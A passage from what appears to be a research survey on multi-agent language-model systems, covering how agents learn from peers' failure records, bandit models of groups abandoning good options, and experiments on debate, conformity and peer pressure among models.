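The three results are compatible. The ALFWorld failures had changed nothing in the simulated household and contained little information, so removing them did no harm. When a failure has changed something, or when the next agent would otherwise make the same choice, the diagnosis needs to stay in the record, though the exact command may not need to.

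### Similar models, similar mistakes

A fourth explanation is that models tend to make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, but a majority vote scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Forecasters will err together when something unlikely happens, so part of this correlation isn't evidence that the models are alike.

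Raw agreement can also overstate similarity in multiple-choice tests, because some wrong options attract almost every model. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by comparing how often two models give the same wrong answer with the rate expected from their individual error rates and from how often other models coincide on that question. Such corrections are uncertain when samples are small. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Claude on 46 difficult science questions. In a comparison based on only 12 questions that both got wrong, the excess of identical answers was not statistically significant.

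A failure record from a peer built on the same model is useful because the agent reading it is likely to be considering the same approach. But the reader is also likely to find the approach as plausible as the peer did, and to accept the same wrong diagnosis. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) analyses a related problem, in which a model receives wrong answers from outside. The model is more likely to accept a wrong answer if it already leans towards it. So if two sources are wrong equally often, the one whose mistakes resemble the reader's own is more harmful.

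### How to isolate learning from a peer's failure

None of these experiments measures whether an agent learns from a peer's failure itself. Pakhomov and colleagues come closest, because their agents took over another model's work, but the helpful note supplied the correct value as well as the mistake. A better test would give the agent a failure and its cause, leave it to find an alternative, and check that it doesn't avoid the failed approach in cases where that approach would work.

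A test could use the compiler case as the task and the prefix-byte method as the peer's failure. Half of the agents would face the same 32-kilobyte limit, and the other half would have no limit, so the method would work for them. A good warning could improve the result only if agents working alone chose this method fairly often and a workable alternative existed.

Each agent would receive one of three notes of equal length. One is about something unrelated. Another mentions that a peer tried prefix bytes but omits the outcome, which controls for the possibility that naming a method makes agents use it. The last adds that the method failed and why. The effect of learning about the failure is then

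d = share using the method after the note without the outcome − share using it after the note with the failure

and the quantity of interest is

learning = d with the same limit − d without a limit

Suppose the failure note lowers use of the method from 60% to 20% among agents with the limit, and from 60% to 50% among those without. The learning score is then 40 − 10 = 30 percentage points. Agents that ignore the note score zero, as do agents that avoid everything labelled a failure. The unrelated note shows whether mentioning the method changed behaviour at all.

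The same set-up could compare peers' failures with an agent's own. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) does something similar for simple mistakes by placing an identical error either in the user's message or in the model's own previous answer. A label such as "you wrote this" is probably not enough to make an agent treat a failure as its own. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), telling models who wrote a piece of insecure code barely changed how they rated it, but they rated it more leniently when they had actually written it earlier in the conversation. Researchers should therefore let some agents fail for themselves and present the same failures to other agents as a peer's report.

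To separate reading a note from using it, researchers could put the note in some agents' context and require others to open a message board to see it. They could also vary the peer's model. Using Pakhomov and colleagues' method of restoring an identical saved state, they could test every note at the same point in the task. The experiment would still need to be large. Detecting a fall from 60% to 50% with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, takes roughly 390 independent runs per note. Detecting a ten-point difference between two such falls takes about twice as many in each group.

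## Whether visible failures make a group drop a good option

A group of agents can abandon the better of two options even if every agent sees all attempts and their outcomes and heeds every failure. Suppose one option succeeds 60% of the time and the other 40%, the agents don't know these rates, and their shared record starts with one trial of each. There is a 16% chance (0.4 × 0.4) that the better option fails its first trial and the worse one succeeds. Their recorded success rates are then 0% and 100%. If every later agent picks the option with the higher recorded rate, nobody tries the better one again, because the worse option's early success keeps its rate above zero however often it fails afterward.

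The total risk is higher because a group can also get stuck on the worse option after both first trials fail, which happens with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The two options then have equally bad records, so agents choose between them at random until one succeeds, and the group stays with that one. It is the worse option 40% of the time, which adds 0.24 × 0.4, or about 0.10, to the risk. In total, more than a quarter of such groups settle permanently on the worse option. Researchers call it a learning failure when a group stops trying the best option after only a few trials.

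The evidence that would correct the group does not exist, because no agent has run the trials that would produce it. This differs from an information cascade, where evidence is hidden. An agent could run a trial, but it would have to pick the option that looks worse, and most of the benefit would go to later agents. Trying an option to learn about it is called exploration, and an agent that does one task and then leaves has no reason of its own to explore.

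Agents can reason more carefully than by trusting an average based on one trial, but this helps less than one might expect. Suppose they start out thinking every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and update by Bayes' rule. After the unlucky start, they expect the better option to succeed a third of the time and the other option two-thirds of the time. They go back to the better option only if their estimate for the other falls to a third, which takes a run of bad luck because its true rate is 40%. The better option gets a second trial after only about half of these unlucky starts. In the other half, the group never recovers, even though every agent draws the right conclusion from the record.

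### How likely a group is to get stuck

*Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) proves that the problem doesn't depend on starting with a single trial. In its model, T agents arrive one after another. Each sees the full record, picks one of two options, succeeds or fails, and leaves. The true success rates are μ₁ for the better option and μ₂ for the other, with a gap of Δ = μ₁ − μ₂. The record starts with N₀ trials of each option.

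The agents don't have to follow the averages exactly. Each agent gives both options a score and picks the higher one, and a score can lie anywhere in the range

average success rate so far ± √(η ÷ n)

where n is the number of times the record shows that option being tried. The number η (eta) sets how far agents may depart from the average, and the range narrows as trials accumulate. If η is zero, agents simply follow the averages. A larger η allows for optimists, which score each option at the top of its range, pessimists, which score it at the bottom, and agents that choose partly at random.

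The main theorem says that if all agents behave in this way, then

P(learning failure) ≥ e^(−O(η))

where O(η) stands for at most some constant times η. The constant depends on the problem, but the number of agents does not appear in the formula at all. A group of a million is therefore not guaranteed a better chance of finding its way back than a group of a thousand.

The failure occurs if, by chance, the better option does badly in its initial trials and the worse option's average never falls much below its true rate. Averages move less as trials accumulate, so if the worse option's average doesn't fall that far early on, it probably never will. The two events concern different options, so they are independent and their probabilities multiply.

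More initial trials help only slowly when the options are close. For agents that follow the averages, the guaranteed risk shrinks in proportion to 1/√N₀, where N₀ is the number of initial trials of each option, so four times as many trials only halve it. This holds while N₀ is below roughly 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap between the options. This limit is about 25 trials of each option for a gap of 20 percentage points, and 400 for a gap of 5. Beyond it, the guaranteed risk falls much faster.

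The researchers measure regret, which is the expected number of successes if every agent chose the better option, minus the expected number given what the agents actually choose. In the worked example, at least 25.6% of groups get stuck, and each stuck agent's chance of success is 20 percentage points lower, so the regret is at least about 0.05 successes per agent. That is about 50 lost successes among 1,000 agents and 50,000 among a million. A good bandit algorithm explores enough that its regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of agents, so going from 1,000 agents to a million roughly doubles it.

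Another theorem in the same paper covers options that nobody has tried. Suppose agents share a belief about the success rates of two options, A and B, and the true rates are drawn from the distribution they believe in. If they expect A to succeed 20 percentage points more often than B, then the chance that nobody ever tries B is at least 20%.

The proof uses the fact that under Bayes' rule, the agents' estimate of A's advantage can rise or fall as results for A come in, but cannot change on average. If we stop tracking the estimate when an agent first picks B, or after the last agent if none does, its final value must therefore still average 0.2. The estimate is zero or less whenever an agent picks B, and it can never exceed 1, so the probability that no agent picks B must be at least 20%.

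If a report of a peer's failure leaves agents expecting 20 points less from one approach than from another, there is at least a 20% chance that none of them ever tests the approach that failed, even if they all weigh the report correctly. Often that approach is worse, and the group loses nothing by skipping it. But if the report was misleading, the group never finds out.

These results depend on outcomes that vary from one attempt to the next, so they have little bearing on a fault like the payments service's misleading success code, which any agent can reproduce. They apply better to training runs, or to peers that sometimes carry out a good approach badly. The model also assumes that a trial of one option reveals nothing about the other. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) identifies exactly when following the best current estimate succeeds in the long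 run for agents that know how the options' payoffs are related. It succeeds in some cases because results from the popular option also reveal that another is better.

Variety among agents can help too. Banihashem and colleagues cite work in which agents choose different options because their circumstances differ, and under some strong assumptions this variety replaces deliberate exploration. In the compiler example, an agent without the 32-kilobyte limit might well use the prefix-byte method and give the other agents new evidence about it.

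### A few optimists are enough

The remedy in Banihashem and colleagues' model is to have some agents be optimistic about rarely tried options. These optimists add a bonus to each option's observed success rate, and the bonus shrinks as the option is tried more. In the worked example, the better option has failed its only trial and the other has succeeded in 4 of 10. An optimist with η = 1 scores the better option at 0 + √(1/1) = 1 and the other at 0.4 + √(1/10), or about 0.72, so it tries the better option again. If that trial also fails, the better option's score drops to √(1/2), or about 0.71, and the next optimist goes back to the other one.

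Not everyone has to behave like this. If a share q of agents are optimists and arrive at random among the others, regret is at most on the order of

T × e^(−Ω(η)) + η ÷ q

for a given gap, where Ω(η) means at least some constant times η. The share q appears only in the part that doesn't grow with T. Halving the number of optimists may double that part, since it takes twice as long for enough of them to arrive, but once they have tested the better option sufficiently, the others see the results and follow. The remaining agents can even be quite pessimistic.

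How optimistic the agents are matters more. With a fixed η, some risk of permanent failure remains, and regret still grows in proportion to T. Regret falls to the logarithmic rate only if η grows with the logarithm of the number of agents. UCB ("upper confidence bound"), a standard bandit algorithm, uses this extreme optimism. Pessimism never helps in this model. If every agent scores options at the bottom of their range, the guaranteed risk is about the same as for agents that follow the averages, however mild or severe the pessimism.

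The result suggests that designers of shared stores should record how often agents have tried an approach as well as whether it failed. An optimist can't tell one unlucky trial from fifty consistent failures if the entry just reads "failed". An instruction such as the "do not re-test" note in Amazon's recommendation experiments would also prevent the trials that optimists are there to make. That note was correct, but a similar one would be risky after a single noisy result.

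### Agents that make several attempts

An AI agent often makes many attempts within a task, which gives it some reason to explore for its own benefit. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) shows that this does not, in general, produce enough exploration for the whole group. In the paper's model, each agent makes m decisions in a row, plans them as well as possible given the record, and then leaves. For any fixed m, the group still has a positive chance of giving up on the better option after a few trials, and average regret grows in proportion to the number of agents.

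This holds whether an agent cares about its total number of successes, needs only one success, or must avoid any failure. An agent explores only as long as the information might help it within its own m decisions. Once an option's record is so bad that even a string of successes would not make it the better choice soon enough for an agent to benefit, no agent tries it, so each new agent faces the same calculation.

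The guaranteed risk shrinks exponentially as m grows, so long-running agents may be much safer than this suggests. The researchers leave open how fast the actual risk falls. The proof assumes that each attempt carries a small penalty and that agents can skip attempts. Without the penalty or the option to skip, the group can succeed if each agent needs only one success. An agent that succeeds at once has nothing to lose from its remaining attempts, so if it picks at random, it will sometimes test the neglected option. Developers could copy this by having agents that finish early use some of their remaining attempts on approaches with few recorded trials.

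### When agents wait for others to explore

Agents that stay in the same environment have another reason not to explore, since others might do it for them. Suppose a test uses 10,000 tokens and has a 10% chance of revealing a method that saves every agent 50,000. The expected saving is 5,000 tokens for one agent, which therefore won't run the test, but 50,000 for a group of ten. If the chance is 30%, the expected saving for one agent is 15,000 tokens, which is more than the test uses, but each agent would still prefer that another agent run it.

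Economists study this problem as strategic experimentation. Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, treat information from a trial as a public good, which everyone can use whether or not they contributed. They also find that, despite the incentive to free-ride, an agent may experiment more now because this brings forward the results of others' experiments. In a related model, Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, find that free-riding leaves experimentation inefficiently low whenever players act only on their current beliefs. The behavior of human subjects in *Bandits in the lab* (2021) was also consistent with free-riding.

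Less visibility can sometimes help. Heidhues, Rady and Strack (2012), in *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, compare groups whose results are public with groups whose members see only their own results and can send each other simple messages. With public results, the group stops experimenting at the same level of doubt as a single agent would, although it has more to gain from continuing. The group can sustain the ideal amount of experimentation when results are private, if its members start optimistic enough and a good option doesn't produce successes too often.

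Groups can avoid free-riding even when results are public. Hörner, Klein and Rady show that efficient outcomes are possible in many of these models if players can respond to what others did earlier as well as to current beliefs. A developer who owns all the agents can more simply assign the test to one of them, as the Advisor does in Zhang and colleagues' system. The problem is more serious for stores such as cq and Stack Overflow for Agents, where agents belong to different organisations. Stack Overflow awards reputation for testing advice, but this does little to get warnings tested, because agents that heed a warning don't try the option and so have no result to report.

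### Language models that can watch their peers

Language models do not necessarily explore better than the agents in these theories. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, even GPT-5 often settled on the worse of two peers, one that answered correctly 50% of the time rather than 60%. Telling agents to balance exploration and exploitation did not reliably help. In another test, where ten agents built on a small model each held different documents, agents given that instruction made worse choices of peer than agents that chose at random. Adding an explicit bonus for rarely tested peers, as UCB does for rarely tested options, worked considerably better.

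Jha and colleagues used a 25-armed bandit experiment to test whether agents benefit at all from seeing each other's results. Each of the ten agents played for its own reward and had 4,096 tokens per round to decide whether to look at a peer's last result and to choose an arm. An agent that used up its tokens before choosing earned nothing that round.

For comparison, the researchers ran two algorithms that involve no language model. Ordinary UCB plays alone and adds a bonus to arms it has tried less often. A social version applies the same rule twice, first to decide whether to learn from a particular peer or rely on itself, and then to pick an arm. Over 100 rounds, the social version earned 25.7 more per agent than the solitary one, mainly because learning from peers helped it find good arms sooner.

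Three language models did not manage this:

| Model | Change in total reward when agents could watch peers | Change in reward per token |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | +1.5% | −29.6% |
| Ministral 3 14B | +4.0% | −41.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −20.7% | −51.9% |

Only GPT-OSS's fall in reward per token was statistically significant. When Jha and colleagues compared populations at the same number of tokens, no model showed a clear gain or loss from watching peers. The safest reading is that useful information from peers made little difference to two of the models and probably hurt GPT-OSS.

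Each agent gained from copying. When a GPT-OSS agent used an arm it had learned about from a peer, that arm was better than any it had found itself in 93.2% of the cases where a comparison was possible. But because everyone copied, fewer agents were looking for better arms. GPT-OSS populations that could watch peers soon used far fewer different arms than populations that could not, and the same was true of Qwen populations for much of the run. Qwen agents also used so many tokens deciding whether and whom to watch that they completed only 81.0% of their turns, compared with 98.1% when they played alone.

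A narrower search doesn't always lower rewards, at least in the short run. In a variant with practically unlimited arms, all three models discovered fewer arms on their own when they could watch peers, but GPT-OSS earned somewhat more as long as payoffs stayed the same. The gain disappeared when payoffs changed at least every 25 rounds. This fits the theory, since a group that has stopped exploring loses most when its favourite option is no longer the best.

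Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, also found that visibility can help. Ten agents built on a small Qwen model played six games. The researchers varied how many peers' past actions each agent could see, but never showed agents their peers' payoffs. Groups generally did better with more visibility in a bandit game where one agent's trial of an unknown option informed everyone, but did best with none in a game where agents could free-ride on others' contributions. The researchers conclude that visibility spreads whatever behaviour already attracts individual agents. It therefore helps while agents are still spreading news of a good option, and does harm once they would all rather leave the work to others.

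### Forcing agents to explore

Jha and colleagues then tried to fix both problems. To help agents finish their turns, they reserved 2,048 of the 4,096 tokens for choosing an arm. To widen the search, they blocked agents from watching peers on a random 15% of turns and made them pull an arm they had neither tried nor seen, if any remained. They also applied each fix to solitary agents, to separate its effect from the effect of watching peers.

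Each repair fixed the problem it targeted. The token reserve raised Qwen's share of completed turns by 19.5 percentage points, and forced exploration made GPT-OSS populations use a wider range of arms. But neither made agents that watched peers reliably better than solitary agents given the same repair. With the token reserve, watching peers helped Qwen and Ministral slightly but still hurt GPT-OSS. Forced exploration raised Ministral's reward by 1.03 per round when agents played alone, but by only 0.33 when they could watch peers, partly because more of them then ran out of tokens.

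This result need not contradict the theorem about optimists, because the experiment differs from the theorem's setting in two ways. First, the theorem assumes that the other agents read the new results and act on them sensibly. Language models may not do this, and Jha and colleagues suggest that they are poor at weighing peers' discoveries against their own. Second, an optimist returns to an option that has had one bad result, whereas the forced trials made these agents pull arms they knew nothing about. As long as such arms remained, the rule never sent an agent back to an arm that had failed through bad luck, so the experiment does not test the remedy for the 0.16 case.

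All three models are also small by current standards. The Gemini 4 Argon agents succeeded on Eichhorn and colleagues' message board, which suggests that stronger models can coordinate a search when the benefits are clear. However, those agents never had to decide when to retry an option.

### When agents copy and revise each other's skills

Real agents can improve what they copy, which might make up for a narrower search. Jha and colleagues first tested a simpler case, in which agents chose among eight fixed written procedures for scheduling jobs. Agents that could watch peers did better than solitary agents when the solitary agents could use only the procedure they started with. Most of this advantage disappeared when every agent could obtain all eight procedures.

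In the main study, agents wrote and revised their own skill files for IFBench, a test in which each answer must satisfy several precise instructions. Populations of five agents learned for 49 rounds from the same 100 examples. In each round, an agent could revise a skill, test one or change nothing. In the social populations, it could instead copy the skill a peer had just used, along with its score. The researchers ran six populations for each condition and then measured accuracy on 200 other examples.

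Watching peers affected the two models differently. GLM-5.3-Flash populations that watched peers improved sooner and averaged 1.3 percentage points higher accuracy over the whole run, but populations of agents working alone had nearly caught up by the end. GPT-OSS-120B populations that watched peers were no more accurate, but they used a third fewer tokens while learning because agents copied skills instead of revising and testing their own. At equal token use, watching peers gave neither model a clear advantage over working alone.

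The researchers also traced each skill back to the first revision it descended from. Solitary populations of five ended with about five separate lineages, as expected. Social GPT-OSS populations ended with one, and GLM populations with 2.3 on average. Agents did build on what they copied, since 83% of the final skills in the GPT-OSS populations had passed from one agent to another and been revised further. But in a population with a single lineage, all the agents are building on one early discovery and have given up on whatever the other starting points might have led to.

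The timing of observations mattered more than access to peers. Jha and colleagues had agents watch peers four times, either all within the first ten rounds or once in each quarter of the run. GLM populations that spread out their observations finished 2.4 points above those that watched early and 3.0 points above solitary ones. The difference between schedules was in the same direction for GPT-OSS, but too uncertain to support a conclusion. Watching early probably helped less because peers had little to offer at first. Under the early schedule, 79% of the skills that GLM agents copied differed from the file they all started with, compared with 96% under the spread-out schedule.

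This result gives some support to temporary independence. But it comes from six populations per schedule and one benchmark, and the spread-out agents also looked at their peers early on, though less often. Closing off access after the tenth round did not help either model.

### From copied successes to avoided failures

These experiments mostly measure how agents copy successes. In the bandit, agents could see a peer's poor payoff, but Jha and colleagues analysed the arms that agents took up from peers, not those they avoided. The best arm's average payoff also usually exceeded a typical arm's by much more than the random variation in a single result, so one unlucky pull would seldom have made the best arm look ordinary. In the 60% and 40% example, a single trial is often misleading. The narrowed search shows that agents neglect options when they see something good elsewhere, but not whether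 they would drop a good option because they saw it fail.

The researchers could test this with a small change to the set-up. They fixed every random payoff in advance, so they could rerun the same game and change only one payoff, making the result poor the first time any agent pulls the best arm. They could then count how many rounds pass before an agent tries that arm again. Comparing agents that see the poor result with agents that don't would show how much of the delay comes from visibility.

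The skill-file study provides even less evidence about failures, because agents could copy only the skill a peer had chosen to use. Proposed revisions scored lower on average than the skills they were meant to improve, but the agents that made them usually went back to a better version. Their peers therefore rarely saw the failed revisions and may have repeated them. A record of those failures might have saved tokens, or it might have narrowed the search further.

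## Whether debate corrects errors or spreads them

In multi-agent debate, several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own, usually over two or more rounds. Each agent can see its peers' mistakes, but nothing identifies them as such. If one agent answers 560 and another answers 595, each has to decide whether the other's answer is a correction or a mistake. Unlike the song market described earlier, which had no right answers, most debate experiments use questions with known answers, so researchers can count how many errors a discussion removes and adds.

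### How much of the gain comes from voting

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, proposed the version of debate that much later work builds on. Three copies of ChatGPT first solved a problem alone. Then, over two rounds, each received the others' solutions and was asked to update its own. In one example, two copies had to count the gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy correctly answered 595, while the other made algebra mistakes and answered 225. After reading the correct solution, the mistaken copy corrected the number of rubies but not the number of emeralds, and answered 560. In the next round it answered 595.

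On arithmetic problems, a single agent got 67.0% right, a majority vote of three got 69.0%, and debate got 81.8%. On school mathematics the figures were 77%, 81% and 85%, each plus or minus about four points, so debate's lead over voting may be due to chance. In some cases all the agents were wrong at first and still reached the right answer through debate, which voting could not have done. Du and colleagues remarked that the agents were "agreeable". Prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better answers.

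In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the benefit of having several agents from the benefit of letting them talk. They gave five copies of a small model seven tests, ranging from arithmetic to professional medicine, and compared a vote on the copies' first answers with a vote on their answers after debate.

| Average accuracy over seven tests | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
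| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote on the first answers, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds of debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Debate usually beat a single agent but not a vote on the agents' first answers, and more rounds made it worse. Much of the gap between voting and debate for Qwen comes from arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and two rounds of debate scored 76%. Debate led by one to three points on medicine and one test of common sense. A larger model, with 32 billion parameters, did about equally well with either method on the two tests the researchers gave it. Voting had helped much less in the 2023 arithmetic test, perhaps because three agents that each make a different mistake produce no majority.

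Choi and colleagues explain their result with a model in which each agent keeps a tally for every answer. If an agent's tally is three for the right answer and two for a wrong one, it gives the right answer with probability 3/5. It then reads five answers, including its own, from agents with the same tally. On average, three of these are right and two are wrong. Adding them makes the tally six to four, so the probability is still 3/5. An individual debate may drift towards the truth or away from it, but the expected belief stays the same from round to round, which makes the process a martingale. Voting, by contrast, turns a small individual advantage into a larger one for the group.

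The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that agents count their peers' answers but ignore how good those answers are. The model therefore describes what debate achieves when agents can't tell a correction from a mistake. In the experiments, the agents' average accuracy did stay nearly flat across rounds. Choi and colleagues also estimated the benefit of better judgement by using the answer key to make any agent that found the right answer keep it. Qwen's accuracy then reached 82.9% after five rounds of debate. They also tried nudging agents towards the majority's answer, which doesn't require an answer key. This improved on ordinary debate but was still slightly less accurate than a plain vote on average.

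### Corrections gained and right answers lost

An agent's accuracy after a debate depends on how often it drops its wrong answers and how often it drops its right ones. Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, write this as an accounting identity:

change in accuracy = (share wrong at first × rate corrected) − (share right at first × rate lost)

Suppose an agent answers 70% of questions correctly, and its peers then lead it to correct 25% of its wrong answers and abandon 15% of its right ones. The corrections add 7.5 percentage points to its accuracy (0.30 × 0.25), but the abandoned answers subtract 10.5 (0.70 × 0.15). Accuracy falls from 70% to 67%, even though each wrong answer is more likely to change than each right one.

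At the same two rates, an agent that starts at 40% accuracy would gain 9 points, while one that starts at 90% would lose 11. To break even with a correction rate of 25%, the 70% agent can lose at most 10.7% of its right answers, and the 90% agent at most 2.8%. So as agents improve, they have to become much harder to mislead to avoid losing accuracy through discussion.

Song and colleagues measured both terms by putting 3,000 multiple-choice questions to five older models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. Each model answered alone, then again in a simulated quiz with three to six peers. Before any extra training, lost answers outnumbered corrections, and accuracy therefore fell, in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and subject area. All three exceptions came from the smallest Qwen model, which had started at between 36% and 56% accuracy. That fits the identity, although a Llama model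 of similar size and starting accuracy became less accurate in every area.

The size of the loss depends partly on how the researchers scripted the peers. When a model was right, each peer was equally likely to agree, give the most tempting wrong answer or give the least tempting one, so on average two-thirds of peers opposed the right answer. When the model was wrong, only a third of peers gave the right answer. In a group of competent agents, the right answer would normally have more support. The experiment is better evidence that these models change their answers easily when peers disagree than that debate must lower accuracy.

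Qwen2.5-14B was also influenced more by peers that had agreed with it before. When peers gave a tempting wrong answer, it kept 67.5% of its right answers if they had never agreed with it, but only 54.0% if they always had. It was somewhat more likely to accept corrections from peers with a history of agreement, too.

### What makes an agent give way

*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduced a benchmark called BenchForm and used it to test 11 models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o generation, all now old. When six peers gave the same wrong answer, GPT-4o abandoned 24.4% of the answers it had got right alone, and Llama 3.1 405B abandoned 10.0%. If the peers had been right in earlier rounds, those figures rose to 37.9% and 15.3%. Llama 3 70B abandoned 33.9% of its correct answers after one round in which the peers were right, and 44.4% after five.

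The researchers also reversed the order, so that the peers were wrong in the earlier rounds and right in the last one. The largest models from five families then lost an average of 47.2% of their right answers, even though the peers now agreed with those answers. The peers' earlier bad advice had made the models reject good advice, and any agent that judges a report mainly by who wrote it runs the same risk.

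*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) provides more recent evidence on the effect of the number of peers. The study tested 23 open models, released between 2023 and 2026, on general knowledge (MMLU), difficult science questions (GPQA) and recall of obscure facts (SimpleQA). The table gives the share of a model's right answers that it replaced with its peers' wrong answer.

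| What the peers did | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peer gave a wrong answer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Most gave a wrong answer, one gave the right one | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| All four gave the same wrong answer | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| All four gave it and claimed to be certain | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| All four gave it with a brief reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

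Some of the lost answers were lucky guesses, so a model had little basis for keeping them. But even among MMLU answers that a model had kept against one wrong peer, it gave up 14.7% against four wrong peers. A model's knowledge predicted how often it gave way, but its number of parameters did not. The relationship was especially strong across MMLU subjects, with a correlation of −0.92 between the models' knowledge of a subject and how often they gave way on it. A single dissenting peer helped when it gave the right answer but made little difference when it gave a different wrong answer.

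*Herd Behavior* (Cho, Guntuku and Ungar, 2025), which used models from May 2025 or earlier, measured the probability an agent gave to each possible answer before it heard from a peer. Agents switched answers most often when they had little confidence in their own and already considered the peer's answer likely. They switched in 48% of cases when the peer gave the agent's second choice, compared with 29% when it gave the agent's last choice. This fits the earlier evidence that peers mislead an agent most easily when their mistakes resemble its own. In larger groups, agents also switched more often when the prompt listed the peers that disagreed with them before those that agreed.

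### Second thoughts, yielding and persuasion

An agent that changes its answer during a debate might have changed it without the debate. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, tested this with five copies of GPT-4o, which first answered 4,900 questions alone. On 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed, each copy answered again under three conditions: after reconsidering alone, after seeing its peers' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning. It started from its original answer each time.

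The researchers compared the three results to classify each change of answer. They count a change as conformity if the agent kept its answer when it reconsidered alone but switched to a peer's answer after seeing it without the reasoning. If the agent switched only after it also saw the reasoning, the change looks more like persuasion.

| When the agent changed its answer | Changes | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to another wrong answer |
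|---|---|---|---|---|
| On reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Only with peers' answers in view | 960 | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Only with peers' reasoning in view too | 487 | 146 | 166 | 175 |

Second thoughts account for more changes than both kinds of peer influence together, and for most of the net improvement. Changes that looked like persuasion created slightly more errors than they fixed. This doesn't show that reasons are useless, because that row contains only agents that had kept their answers in the other two conditions, and their questions may have been unusually hard.

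It is fairer to compare agents with equal support among their peers. When agents saw only their peers' answers, those that were wrong and had at least one correct peer adopted the right answer 33.1% of the time, while those that were right adopted a wrong answer 24.4% of the time. So GPT-4o could tell corrections from mistakes to some extent. When agents also saw their peers' reasoning, the figures rose to 40.4% and 32.1%. The reasoning made agents more likely to change their answers in both directions, but no better at choosing when to change. Of the agents that were wrong and stuck to their answer when alone, 49.2% had no peer with the right answer to learn from.

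Full debate made individual agents more accurate on the disputed questions. They were right 36.9% of the time at first, 42.2% after reconsidering alone and 45.9% after seeing their peers' reasoning. The group's vote, however, was equally accurate after debate and after reconsidering alone, at 77.35% over all 4,900 questions. Compared with reconsidering alone, debate turned 107 wrong group answers into right ones and 107 right ones into wrong ones, and it used 57% more tokens.

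Hao and colleagues also tested how much more often models adopt a wrong answer when it comes with a convincing but false explanation. Adding the explanation raised adoption from 64.4% to 87.0% for GPT-4o, from 20.0% to 37.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and from 23.4% to 54.4% for Qwen3-Plus. The researchers had picked cases where GPT-4o seemed susceptible, so its higher rates don't prove that it is easier to mislead than the other two. The increase in all three models matters for failure records that include a diagnosis, since the diagnosis could also be convincing but false.

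### Agents that agree aloud

When an agent yields to its peers, it may have dropped its old view or only stopped stating it. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked inside four open models to tell which had happened. Each question required an intermediate step that nobody in the conversation stated. For example, a model asked for the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands has to work out "Spain" to answer "Madrid". After the agent answered correctly, three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer, such as "Rome", and the agent answered again.

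As the agent began its second answer, the researchers read its internal activity with the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates this activity into words the model is close to producing. They measured how often the agent's original premise, the unstated step, ranked among the top 100 entries in the model's vocabulary, then subtracted the same rate for an unrelated place. A score of 0 means the premise ranked there no more often than the unrelated place. They then repeated the test with the agent's first answer hidden from it.

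| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Gave in, first answer hidden | Premise score after giving in, visible | Premise score after giving in, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

In three of the four models, agents that gave in to the majority still clearly represented the premise of the answer they had abandoned. When their first answer was hidden, agents in all four models did. The agents could therefore work out the premise again from the question, without rereading their earlier words, while stating the majority's answer.

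A represented premise isn't necessarily a belief, and Ni and Zou don't claim that it is. To test whether the premise could still affect the answer, they pushed the model's internal activity towards it. In Qwen3.5-4B, this restored the original answer in 41% of trials, compared with 8% when they pushed towards an unrelated premise. The effect was weaker in the larger Qwen model (19% compared with 9%) and absent in the other two models. The results cover only facts that the models knew well, which made up less than a tenth of the collection.

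If agents often yield in this way, they may agree less than a unanimous verdict after discussion suggests. Still, when copies of each model debated freely, a vote on what the agents said after one round was more accurate than a vote on the hidden views the lens read, for example 78% versus 70% for Qwen3.6-27B. The lens may be useful for flagging suspicious agreement.

### When to overrule the majority

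Agents can also still disagree after a debate, and the majority can be wrong. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 debated 1,754 questions for two rounds. They ended in a two-to-one split on 686 questions, and the lone agent was right on 175 of these (25.5%). Majority voting got 74.3% of all questions right. Choosing the lone agent's answer in just those 175 cases would have raised this to 84.3%.

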